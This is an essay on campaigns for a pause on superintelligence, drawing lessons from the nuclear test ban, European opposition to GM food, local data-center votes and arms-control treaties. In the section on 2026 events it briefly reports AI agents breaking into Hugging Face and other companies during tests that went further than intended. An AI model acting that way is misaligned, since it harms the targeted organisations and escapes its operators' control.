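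The three nuclear powers stopped full-scale testing that fall for nearly three years. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the pause to continue. But the moratorium depended on the governments' willingness to keep it. Talks on a treaty stalled over inspections, and in May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The Soviet military and the Pentagon pressed for new tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, count a record 178 tests in 1962, nearly one every two days.

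### The treaty of 1963

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Afterwards, both leaders wanted to show they could agree on something, and the test ban was available because diplomats had been working on it for four years.

SANE's co-chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, became an unofficial messenger between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins was about to visit Khrushchev for Pope John XXIII, and Kennedy asked him to say that the United States wanted a treaty. When the talks stalled again in early 1963, Kennedy sent him back. Khrushchev was furious. He believed the Americans had signaled that two to four inspections a year would be enough, and he had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three, but Kennedy then asked for more. After six hours with Cousins, Khrushchev agreed to call it an honest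 misunderstanding.

Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft. Kennedy gave the speech on June 10 at American University in Washington, and Khrushchev praised it warmly. On July 2 Khrushchev stopped insisting on a complete ban. American, British and Soviet negotiators needed only ten days in Moscow to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater.

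Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. He set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins planned with White House officials, and he lobbied doubtful Republicans himself. He got the Joint Chiefs of Staff to accept the treaty by promising them an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. On September 24, the Senate voted 80 to 19 for the treaty, which gave it 14 more votes than it needed.

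### Why underground tests stayed legal

Governments could detect nuclear explosions in the air from a distance by sampling the atmosphere. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the only way to be sure which had occurred was to send people to look. The Geneva experts had thought that 170 monitoring stations could identify 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. A few months later, American data suggested that identifying them was much harder, and the US government pressed for more inspections. The data were misleading because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes happen in the Soviet Union. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work, and a new review found the mistake only several years later.

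The two governments bargained over the yearly number of inspections. The Americans came down from 20 to seven in their April 1963 proposal (LBJ Library, 2025), and Kennedy privately considered five. Khrushchev never went above three. The remaining difference of two inspections a year was probably too small to be the main obstacle. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". By July he refused even one inspection, and compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice and leave the bacon.

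Many American officials were also happy to keep testing underground. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in early 1959, when Dulles still considered it politically impossible. McCone wanted to protect the weapons program from a complete ban, and the compromise that campaigners celebrated in 1963 came partly from him.

The treaty did benefit public health. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. After 1963 the American, Soviet and British governments conducted no more atmospheric tests, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. But the arms race did not slow. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before.

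The movement shrank almost at once. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 after only 25 turned up. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Boyer thinks concern faded because the treaty made people feel safer, underground explosions were easy to forget, and nuclear strategy had become a subject for specialists. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds exhaustion and the pull of the movement against the Vietnam War. Vietnam can't explain the start of the decline, since the Student Peace Union collapsed a year before the first American combat units arrived there.

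A complete halt to American tests took another 29 years. Congress cut off funding for them in 1992. The campaigner David Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, credits this to years of renewed protest. The Soviet Union had also just dissolved, which removed the main argument for testing.

### How much credit the campaigners deserve

In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement a large share of the credit, arguing that SANE and similar groups abroad created much of the public concern behind the 1958 pause and that Cousins rescued the negotiations in 1963. Diplomatic explanations give more weight to worries that Kennedy and Khrushchev had independently of the peace movement. Kennedy feared that many more countries would build the bomb. He was especially worried about China, which his advisers hoped a treaty would isolate. Khrushchev had his own quarrel with the Chinese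 and did not want West Germany to get nuclear weapons.

The treaty's contents fit both Wittner's account and a purely diplomatic one. The tests it banned were the ones that frightened parents, but they were also the ones that governments could detect without inspectors.

The government records support Wittner more strongly. World opinion was one of Eisenhower and Dulles's main reasons for considering a halt, and they discussed it in private, where they had no reason to flatter protesters. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling more credit than the government's own arms controllers for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. Officials rarely give protesters such credit. The evidence on Cousins is somewhat weaker, since much of what we know about his talks with Khrushchev comes from his own book. Still, Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy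 Commission at the time, agreed that the April meeting "helped to make history".

The timing supports giving more credit to the diplomats. Thousands of people attended SANE's rally at Madison Square Garden in May 1960, but the U-2 affair wrecked the talks that same month, and public pressure didn't save the testing pause in 1961. It seems most likely that the movement put a test ban on the agenda and made an agreement worthwhile for politicians, while the Cuban crisis and the Soviet Union's split with China determined when they signed one. The movement had less influence over what the treaty covered, because its members wanted to end all tests and neither the American nor the Soviet military was ready to give up underground ones.

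### Protest, allies and public opinion together

A single case can't show whether protest usually needs this kind of help. For his book *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), Marco Giugni, a political scientist in Geneva, studied the environmental, anti-nuclear-power and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. He counted the protests reported in one major newspaper in each country and compared the counts with government policy from year to year, mainly between 1975 and 1995.

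Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, sets out the American part. He measured political allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and by politicians' public statements in favor of a movement's cause. He took public opinion from polls. To test whether the three work together, he multiplied them and asked whether the product predicted the next year's change in policy:

change in policy (year t + 1) = a + b × [protest × allies × opinion] (year t) + error.

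He also ran the calculation with protest alone. The table gives *b* on a standardized scale, where 0 means no relationship and values near 1 or −1 mean a very strong one. In the version shown, he measured allies by their statements.

| Movement and policy | Change the movement wanted | Protest alone | Protest × allies × opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: federal environmental spending | Up | 0.02 | 0.66 |
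| Against nuclear power: nuclear share of electricity | Down | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Peace: defense spending | Down | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Protest alone never moved policy the way the protesters wanted by more than chance could explain. The combination moved environmental policy and, less certainly, nuclear power policy, but it had no measurable effect for the peace movement. Giugni's explanation is that foreign governments limit what a country can do about its own defense, and that officials resist harder on military policy because it is close to what a state considers its core interests. Defense spending is also a crude measure of success for a movement that was mostly trying to stop particular weapons and wars.

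The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each combined result rests on 16 to 20 yearly observations. Giugni tested 25 combinations of protest with allies, opinion or both, and counted a result as significant if it would occur by chance one time in ten. He would therefore expect two or three significant results by chance alone, and he found six, one of them in the wrong direction. His equation also leaves out allies and opinion as separate causes. If protests stay at ten a year while politicians' friendly statements rise from two to four, the product of the two doubles, and the equation attributes to protest part of a change that the politicians may have made without it. Giugni acknowledges these problems and advises caution in interpreting the findings.

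A second analysis, in Giugni and Yamasaki's *The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (2009), works without the equation. They picked out 30 periods in the three countries when protest was clearly high or clearly low, and checked whether policy had changed two years later, or five years later for nuclear power.

| Movement | Policy changed after high protest | Policy changed after low protest |
|---|---|---|
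| Environment | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Against nuclear power | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Peace | 1 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| All | 5 of 14 | 6 of 16 |

Overall, policy changed about as often after periods of little protest as after periods of heavy protest. The reversed pattern for peace probably doesn't mean that protests increase military budgets. Americans marched for peace in the early 1980s because Ronald Reagan was already building up the armed forces, and spending fell later for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War.

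Differences between countries are less reliable. In his original study, Giugni found the strongest combined effect in the United States and the weakest in Italy, but he had no Italian polls on two of the three subjects, and with better data Italy fitted the theory best.

Most Italian parties supported nuclear power before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Afterwards protest surged, and nearly all the big parties changed sides, the last of them just before a referendum already scheduled for 1987. The vote led to a moratorium that ended Italy's nuclear program. In 1990, the Swiss voted for a ten-year moratorium on new plants, when the country's anti-nuclear movement was well past its peak. In both countries, a referendum forced a decision by a set date. The United States has no national referendums, though about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot.

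Superintelligence is like nuclear power in that private companies are building it domestically, so policy on it should be easier to influence than defense policy. But the White House describes its development as a race with China, which makes it more like nuclear weapons. The more officials see it that way, the more the campaign will resemble the peace movements that Giugni found had the least effect.

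### What Americans want done about AI

The campaign already has public opinion on its side. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). The Future of Life Institute's own polls found about as much support for a conditional prohibition, which is unusual for such a drastic proposal.

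How much people care is harder to judge. Gioino compares AI with gun control, which majorities have supported for decades without getting much from Congress. Between 56% and 58% of Americans want stricter gun laws, and close to 90% support background checks. Gioino mentions the usual explanation, that lobbyists outspend a scattered majority. Another likely reason is that opponents of gun laws are more willing than supporters to change their vote over the issue, so senators can disappoint the majority without losing many votes.

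The test ban had deeper support. When 77% of Americans wanted the testing pause to continue, 64% also named war as the country's most urgent problem. The closest figure for AI is the 56% who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the pollsters named the topic for them, and concern about data centers may have little to do with superintelligence. A better measure would be how many people name AI unprompted.

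### The openings of 2026

The summer's incidents came closest to a Bravo moment. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and more news followed of AI agents breaking into real companies. As with Bravo, these were tests that went further than the people running them had intended, but nobody got sick as the fishermen did after Bravo. A break-in at a software company is easy to forget if nobody gets hurt, and it leaves no physical trace like the nuclear fallout found in children's teeth.

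In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, and within days the heads of the leading companies called for slower progress. This was the kind of split among experts that Meyer describes. Alex Bores, who had lost his congressional primary in June, told Gioino that 16 members of Congress had contacted him in the week after the resignation, and that seven major presidential candidates had done so since his defeat. All of them were Democrats. AI safety seems to have survived Bores's defeat as a political issue, as the test ban survived Stevenson's in 1956. Bores's new organization, Who Decides, has raised $10 million and wants $20 million more in 2027 to help existing groups in 11 battleground states agree on an agenda.

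Presidential hopefuls also rushed out proposals, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order on September 18 to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom could act within two weeks of Coxon's resignation because California already had the law. Neither governor seems to have proposed a halt. The Sanders-Casar bill proposes one, but Congress has not voted on it.

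President Trump's position on AI has moved, but not far. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under his director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He now talks about AI's dangers as something to manage rather than a hoax, but he still treats slowing down as a way to lose to China. A prohibition would require him to give up that view. Eisenhower also hesitated for years, but his secretary of state argued for a halt to nuclear testing. Trump doesn't appear to have a comparable adviser.

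| Opening | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by AI agents, summer | AI companies; new PauseAI supporters in Britain | Companies paused some training and releases |
| Coxon's resignation and the executives' appeals, September | Newsom; members of Congress; candidates | One state order; otherwise meetings, plans and a bill |
| Local ballot measures, November 3 | Voters | Binding limits on data centers in some places |
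| Congressional elections, November 3 | Voters | A change of majority, no law yet |

None of these decisions stops anyone from working towards superintelligence. The binding ones came where a governor could use an existing law or voters had a measure on the ballot.

The new Congress will probably be friendlier, but it can't easily overrule the president. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, the top of the range reported after the election, they will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need every Democrat, 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. That much support is hard to imagine for a ban on superintelligence, which many Democrats haven't endorsed. More modest rules on testing might attract enough Republicans, since 53% of Republican voters want more regulation and more than 60 Trump allies asked him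 in May to have powerful models approved before release.

The next good chance for a federal ban is therefore January 2029, when a new president takes office, unless a disaster comes first. Kennedy's treaty was ready for the Senate less than a year after the Cuban crisis because negotiators had spent years on the details. Campaigners could likewise use the next two years to get candidates to commit to a specific bill and to settle its definitions with the Republicans whose votes it would need.

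## Pressure on companies, their customers and their building sites

Campaigners who can't expect a federal ban before 2029 can put pressure on companies in the meantime. A company will give up a technology if it expects that using it will cost more than dropping it, even if it doesn't agree that the technology is dangerous.

The sociologist Rachel Schurman argued in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that researchers had studied how governments help or hinder movements but had paid little attention to industries. She developed the idea of an industry's opportunity structure to explain how campaigners in Western Europe defeated genetically modified (GM) food. The term covers the economic, organizational and cultural features that make it easy or hard for activists to change what companies do. Activists benefit, for example, when companies compete fiercely for the same customers, or when one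 large buyer can force all its suppliers to adapt.

### How European supermarkets dropped GM food

GM crops carry genes that scientists inserted in the laboratory, for example to make soybeans survive a weedkiller. Farmers adopted them quickly, and the area planted worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach Us* (Mohorčich 2018).

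British shoppers were willing to buy genetically modified food at first. In the summer of 1996, a tomato paste in cans labeled "genetically altered" outsold its competitors. But that March, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the admission gave people a good reason to doubt officials who told them a new food was safe. In the autumn, American soybeans arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't tell which they were eating.

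Greenpeace tried to block some of the ships. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets at supermarkets, and the Confédération Paysanne, a French union of small farmers, destroyed modified seed and presented the technology as a threat to independent farming. Other activists pulled up test plots. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because companies had to pay for security. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 28% to 53% in Belgium and from 51% to 81% in Greece, though it hardly changed in the Netherlands.

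Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, was the first big retailer to give way. In March 1998 it promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, after finding mainly American suppliers that would keep modified soybeans separate (Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998)). Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed within a day of each other in March 1999. Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) reports that Sainsbury's had formed a consortium with chains in France, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy to find unmodified ingredients. Tesco, the market leader, and the food manufacturer Unilever joined in April, after which every major British chain favored GM-free ingredients (Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999)).

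The supermarket chains dropped GM food even though most of their customers hadn't demanded it. In Tesco's survey, one customer in four wanted GM products off the shelves. Marks & Spencer told members of the House of Lords that a rather small percentage of its customers had demanded its ban, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. But even fewer customers actively wanted GM food, so a chain had little to lose by dropping it.

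A rough calculation suggests that losing even a few customers could have made it worthwhile for Tesco to change its products. The Independent reported that Tesco had sales of £18.5 billion, and that just over 150 of its 20,000 own-brand products contained modified soy or corn. If one customer in a hundred had left for a rival, and Tesco earned 5% on its sales, it would have lost about £9 million in profit a year. Changing the 150 products would then have been worthwhile if it cost less than about £60,000 per product each year. Since the products carried Tesco's name, a complaint about one of them could also damage the others.

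Iceland and most other retailers kept allowing GM animal feed because separating it had become too costly, according to Iceland's account in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"*. This exception fits Schurman's theory well.

### The approval freeze and the trade dispute

Meanwhile, European governments were making it nearly impossible to get new GM crops approved. According to Mohorčich, activists found sympathetic governments, including those of Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and supplied them with scientific papers and experts. Those governments then raised objections or asked for more data. One activist remembered the companies' applications as "really quite sketchy", which made them easy to criticize. Approvals had stopped by late 1998.

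In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes among member governments, enough to keep any application from getting the 62 it needed. The European Commission could have approved crops over their objections but chose not to, so approvals stopped in all fifteen member countries.

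How much the supermarkets contributed to this is debatable. Austria and Luxembourg had banned a modified corn in early 1997, a year before the supermarket chain Iceland made its announcement, so the political shift began without the retailers. The retailers' withdrawal of modified ingredients matters more for what people ate, because importing modified soybeans remained legal throughout.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about Europe's freeze on approving GM crops. A panel ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay and that six countries' bans lacked a proper risk assessment. By then Europe had introduced its labeling rules and, in 2004, started approving crops again. The ruling changed little in the shops, because a trade panel can't make supermarkets stock food they think will drive customers away. In 2015 the EU let each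 country ban the growing of approved GM crops, and most did. Spain grows nearly all of Europe's small GM harvest, which is a single type of insect-resistant corn.

Europe has since loosened its rules for newer methods. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament adopted a regulation on crops made with techniques such as gene editing (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have verified this. Plants with larger changes, and any that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide, stay under the old GM rules. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, which will be about the summer of 2028. Edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no similar exemption from the GM rules (Regnault-Roger, Thibier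 and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) quotes opponents who said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Opponents had kept older GMOs out of most European fields for almost 30 years, but scientists then developed a method that fitted the old definition less neatly. A ban on superintelligence would face the same problem of definition much sooner.

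### Why the same arguments failed in America

American activists used many of the same arguments, but by 2006 nearly 90% of the US soybean crop was genetically modified. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting Capital*, compared the United States with Britain and concluded that the American movement had negligible impact.

One reason was that the American grocery market was less concentrated. The four largest chains had 27% of sales, compared with over 70% in Britain, according to a blog summary of the article, *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017). American activists therefore had to win over more chains to cover most of the market. American chains were also more inclined to side with food manufacturers. Their customers trusted regulators more than Europeans did and cared more about price and convenience. No law required GM food to be labeled, so even worried shoppers couldn't easily avoid it.

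In 2000, activists found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, but Americans kept eating other GM corn.

American activists did win where the industry looked more like Europe's. Fast-food chains buy huge numbers of potatoes and have brands to protect, so when the chains worried about campaigns against GM french fries, farmers stopped planting Monsanto's modified potato. Gerber dropped GM ingredients from its baby food in 1999, although its parent company, Novartis, sold GM seeds. Monsanto gave up on a modified wheat in 2004 after farmers began to fear losing buyers in Europe and Japan. These cases are good evidence for Schurman's theory, because American culture can't explain why GM potatoes failed and GM soybeans succeeded in the same country.

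### Harrison's lessons for an AI pause

Charlie Harrison studied the European protests in more depth in 2023 to find out whether protest could make the American government pause AI unilaterally within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and ten more on research into social movements, and he surveyed six expert historians.

Harrison was encouraged by how small the successful protests had been. He found no European protest against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. He also thought that events without victims could turn opinion, as the cloning of Dolly the sheep had in 1997. He judged that the main obstacle for AI protesters was a lack of allies in government. He advised them to emphasize injustice, as the crop campaigners had, by condemning a few executives for deciding on everyone's behalf.

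He doubted that consumer campaigns could stop AI development, because companies were not building leading models for short-term profit, AI had too many uses to boycott, and many people got it for free. He advised against sabotaging chip production, because it would alienate supporters and probably not change what the companies did.

The study's history is stronger than its advice. The study examines one successful campaign, and Harrison says he is less confident about the lessons for AI. Some of its evidence also conflicts with other research. Harrison believes hostile press coverage turned Europeans against GM food, but Mohorčich describes work by George Gaskell that found opposition rose with the amount of coverage, whatever its tone.

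Parts of the comparison are out of date. Harrison thought biotech companies had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies had, but that was before Leading the Future. He knew of no politician who clearly supported a pause, and now Sanders and Casar have a bill. Short-term profit also matters more now that OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. The European campaign shows that activists can stop a product, but it doesn't show that they were right to, since most scientists consider the food they opposed as safe as any other.

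### Pressure points in the AI supply chain

Advanced AI depends on very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. Governments have exploited this dependence. Since 2019 the Dutch government, at the urging of the US, has kept ASML's best machines out of China. Activists have less leverage over these companies, because none of the three depends mainly on consumers. Also, when orders exceed supply, Nvidia can sell any chips one customer refuses to another customer. The small number of suppliers therefore mostly helps campaigners who already have a government on their side, for example by making it possible to track chips to verify a treaty.

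Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google are more exposed, because they have famous brands, many other products and employees who sometimes object. They rent out computing power, and they also build leading AI models or invest in companies that do. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after press reports and staff protests about the surveillance of Palestinians. But that unit was only one of a great many customers. Asking Microsoft to stop developing advanced AI is more like asking Monsanto to give up GM seeds than asking Tesco to change 150 recipes, because Microsoft would have to abandon its largest investment.

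Investors helped hurt the biotech companies. In 1999, analysts at Deutsche Bank advised clients to sell shares in companies that depended on GM crops. Some of the largest firms then cut their investment or sold their agricultural divisions, as Schurman and Munro describe in *Fighting for the Future of Food*. AI companies need far more outside money, so a loss of investor confidence could slow them sharply. But disappointing profits are more likely to cause that loss than a campaign is. Shareholders who want a halt can't outvote the founders of Meta or Alphabet, who hold most of the votes.

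Insurers may stop covering AI even without a campaign. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A hospital that can't insure itself against a model's mistakes may decide not to use the model. But the government can step in if it wants the technology badly enough. In 1957, when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear reactors, Congress limited the owners' liability and took on part of the risk itself. An administration that believes it is racing China would probably do something similar for AI.

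Businesses and consumers can cancel their subscriptions, but they usually move to another leading developer. In early 2026 a boycott called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT, and it grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart. The boycott may well have taught AI companies to be careful about military contracts, but moving customers from OpenAI to Anthropic does nothing to stop superintelligence. The Pentagon's interest in the technology is another obstacle, because armed forces can keep paying for it whatever the public buys.

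Tesco could replace modified soy with ordinary soy, and its customers could hardly taste the difference. The closest equivalent for AI would be a capable model from a company that had stopped trying to build superintelligence. Hospitals and banks could switch to it and keep using AI as they do now. None of the leading developers offers this. Sainsbury's and its partners created a market for unmodified ingredients by buying them jointly. A group of large AI customers could try the same by promising their business to the first developer that accepts verifiable limits. The developer would have to be confident that those customers would stay when a rival released a better model.

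### Data centers

Opponents of AI have won most often against data centers. A data center needs a large site, a lot of electricity and usually the approval of a local government. Neighbors bear the nuisance, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. A councillor who approves one may lose the next election, as did some incumbents described in MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026). Refusing is often the safer choice for the councillor, as dropping GM soy was for Tesco.

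On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop AI data center construction nationwide. By then, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums and 12 states were considering them, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. Companies would have to stop building and upgrading these sites, including half-finished ones, but could keep running what they already had.

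The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and give affected communities a veto. They would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. These conditions make the moratorium much harder to lift than the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, and in practice it could work as a permanent ban on new construction.

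The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so American suppliers would lose most of their foreign AI customers along with their domestic ones. Congress doesn't seem to have voted on the bill.

Local opponents have been more successful. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future data centers by roughly two to one. It was the first such vote in the country, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). On November 3, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests, which *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists by type.

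| What voters did on November 3, 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a ban with exceptions or only on large sites | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on large projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved an advisory statement against data centers | 2 |
| Rejected an advisory statement in favor | 7 |
| Refused to open particular land to data centers | 5 |
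| Rejected a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 |

Half of the 40 results forbid at least some construction, and nine are not legally binding. Ohio had 21 of the contests. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned sites using more than 25 megawatts. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) credits much of the success in Ohio to Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that helped ten cities and villages change their charters and won every vote.

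The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against tighter reviews of large projects. The result is weak evidence of support for data centers. The mayor had warned that the reviews would be too expensive for a small city, and they would not have affected the data center already under way (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

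Few of these voters were trying to stop superintelligence. In Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, an organizer in northern Florida says people he meets almost always bring up utility bills and data centers. A poll cited in Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data center in their own community. European shoppers objected to GM food itself, wherever farmers grew it, but someone who objects to a data center because of electricity bills may be satisfied if the company pays for its own power, as Microsoft promised in January 2026, or builds somewhere else.

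### Whether blocking sites slows AI or moves it

A company usually needs only one town to say yes. If each town refuses with probability *p*, and the company asks one town at a time, it will hear on average

p ÷ (1 − p)

refusals before it finds a site. If half of all towns refuse, that is one refusal. If 80% refuse, it is four, and if 95% refuse, it is 19. At six months per refusal, the delay would be half a year, two years or nine and a half years. Companies can shorten it by asking several towns at once. With ten applications, a company has an 89% chance of finding a willing town even if 80% refuse. Local bans therefore do little to slow an industry until they cover nearly all the places with enough land and power.

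Some developers keep the same site after a city blocks their project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a huge data center called Project Blue. The land lay outside the city, so the developer kept it and changed the design to use much less water. Companies can also build on federal land, where local zoning rules have little force, or abroad. OpenAI and its partners are already building a very large campus in Abu Dhabi.

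The German campaign against biotechnology also led some companies to shift investment away from biotech projects in Germany. Klaus Weber, Hayagreeva Rao and L. G. Thomas found in *From Streets to Suites* that protest weakened managers who supported biotechnology inside German drug companies and made investing in Germany look riskier. Weakening those managers was a real success, but the industry continued in other countries.

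Even a real shortage of data centers would delay leading models by less than one might expect. If Scher and colleagues are right that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a company with only half the computing it had planned for a training run would catch up after

log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months. A company that lost a fifth of its planned computing would need about two and a half months. These figures may be too low, because researchers also need computing for the experiments that improve their methods. On the other hand, a company that is short of chips can take some from its customers and use them for training.

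Local measures have so far mostly not affected the largest projects. Port Washington's restrictions apply to future sites, not to the campus already being built there for OpenAI and Oracle. The three moratoriums in Maine last only six months, and the state has few large data centers. Nobody seems to have shown that a local vote delayed the training of a leading model.

Statewide bans would be harder to avoid. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on construction. Texas is one of the main states for new AI data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium there during the campaign, to last until the legislature could pass restrictions. The legislature meets in January 2027, with a new Democratic majority in the House and a Republican Senate. Hinojosa may well settle for smaller tax breaks and stricter rules on power and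 water, which would make data centers more expensive but let companies keep building them.

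## International campaigns and the states that refuse to join

A company that can't build a data center in Texas can build one in Abu Dhabi, and if one country bans superintelligence, another may still build it. The campaign will therefore eventually need a treaty. Small networks of activists have helped win treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but each time the governments with the most to give up refused to join.

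The activists' method has four parts. A well-connected organization takes up the issue, and other groups follow. A few governments, the core states, sponsor a treaty and host the talks. If the usual forum lets one government block a decision, they move the talks to a different forum. Meanwhile, campaigners try to make using the weapon shameful, so that even a government outside the treaty loses something by using it.

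### Who decides which weapons get a campaign

Most objectionable weapons never become the target of a campaign. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the American political scientist Charli Carpenter points out that activists have ignored at least as many comparable weapons as they have got banned. Carpenter attributes this to a few highly connected organizations, often called gatekeepers, whose choice of issues other organizations tend to follow. For weapons, the main gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. When Carpenter was writing, they had taken up landmines and blinding lasers but not depleted uranium shells or autonomous weapons.

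Autonomous weapons soon tested Carpenter's theory. A group of academics had been warning about them since 2004, but hardly any advocacy organization had listened. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organizations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. The timing supports the theory, although armed drones were also in the news by then, which might have drawn other organizations to the issue anyway. Individuals matter too, and the new campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the landmine campaign in the 1990s.

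The Future of Life Institute is well connected among AI researchers, but foreign ministries are more used to dealing with the Red Cross. Neither the Red Cross nor Human Rights Watch seems to have called for a ban on superintelligence. If Carpenter is right, persuading one of them to do so would help a treaty more than collecting another 50,000 signatures.

### The landmine campaign

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, and can do so decades after the war ends. In the early 1990s most armies stocked such mines and considered them lawful. Those who wanted to ban them were mostly surgeons, aid workers and veterans who had seen the injuries in countries such as Cambodia and Afghanistan.

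Six organizations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Jody Williams, its coordinator, ran much of it from Vermont by telephone and fax. By 1997 it had more than a thousand member organizations, and each national campaign chose its own tactics. Decentralized groups did worse than centralized ones in Gamson's sample, but the landmine campaign had a single demand and did not split before it won.

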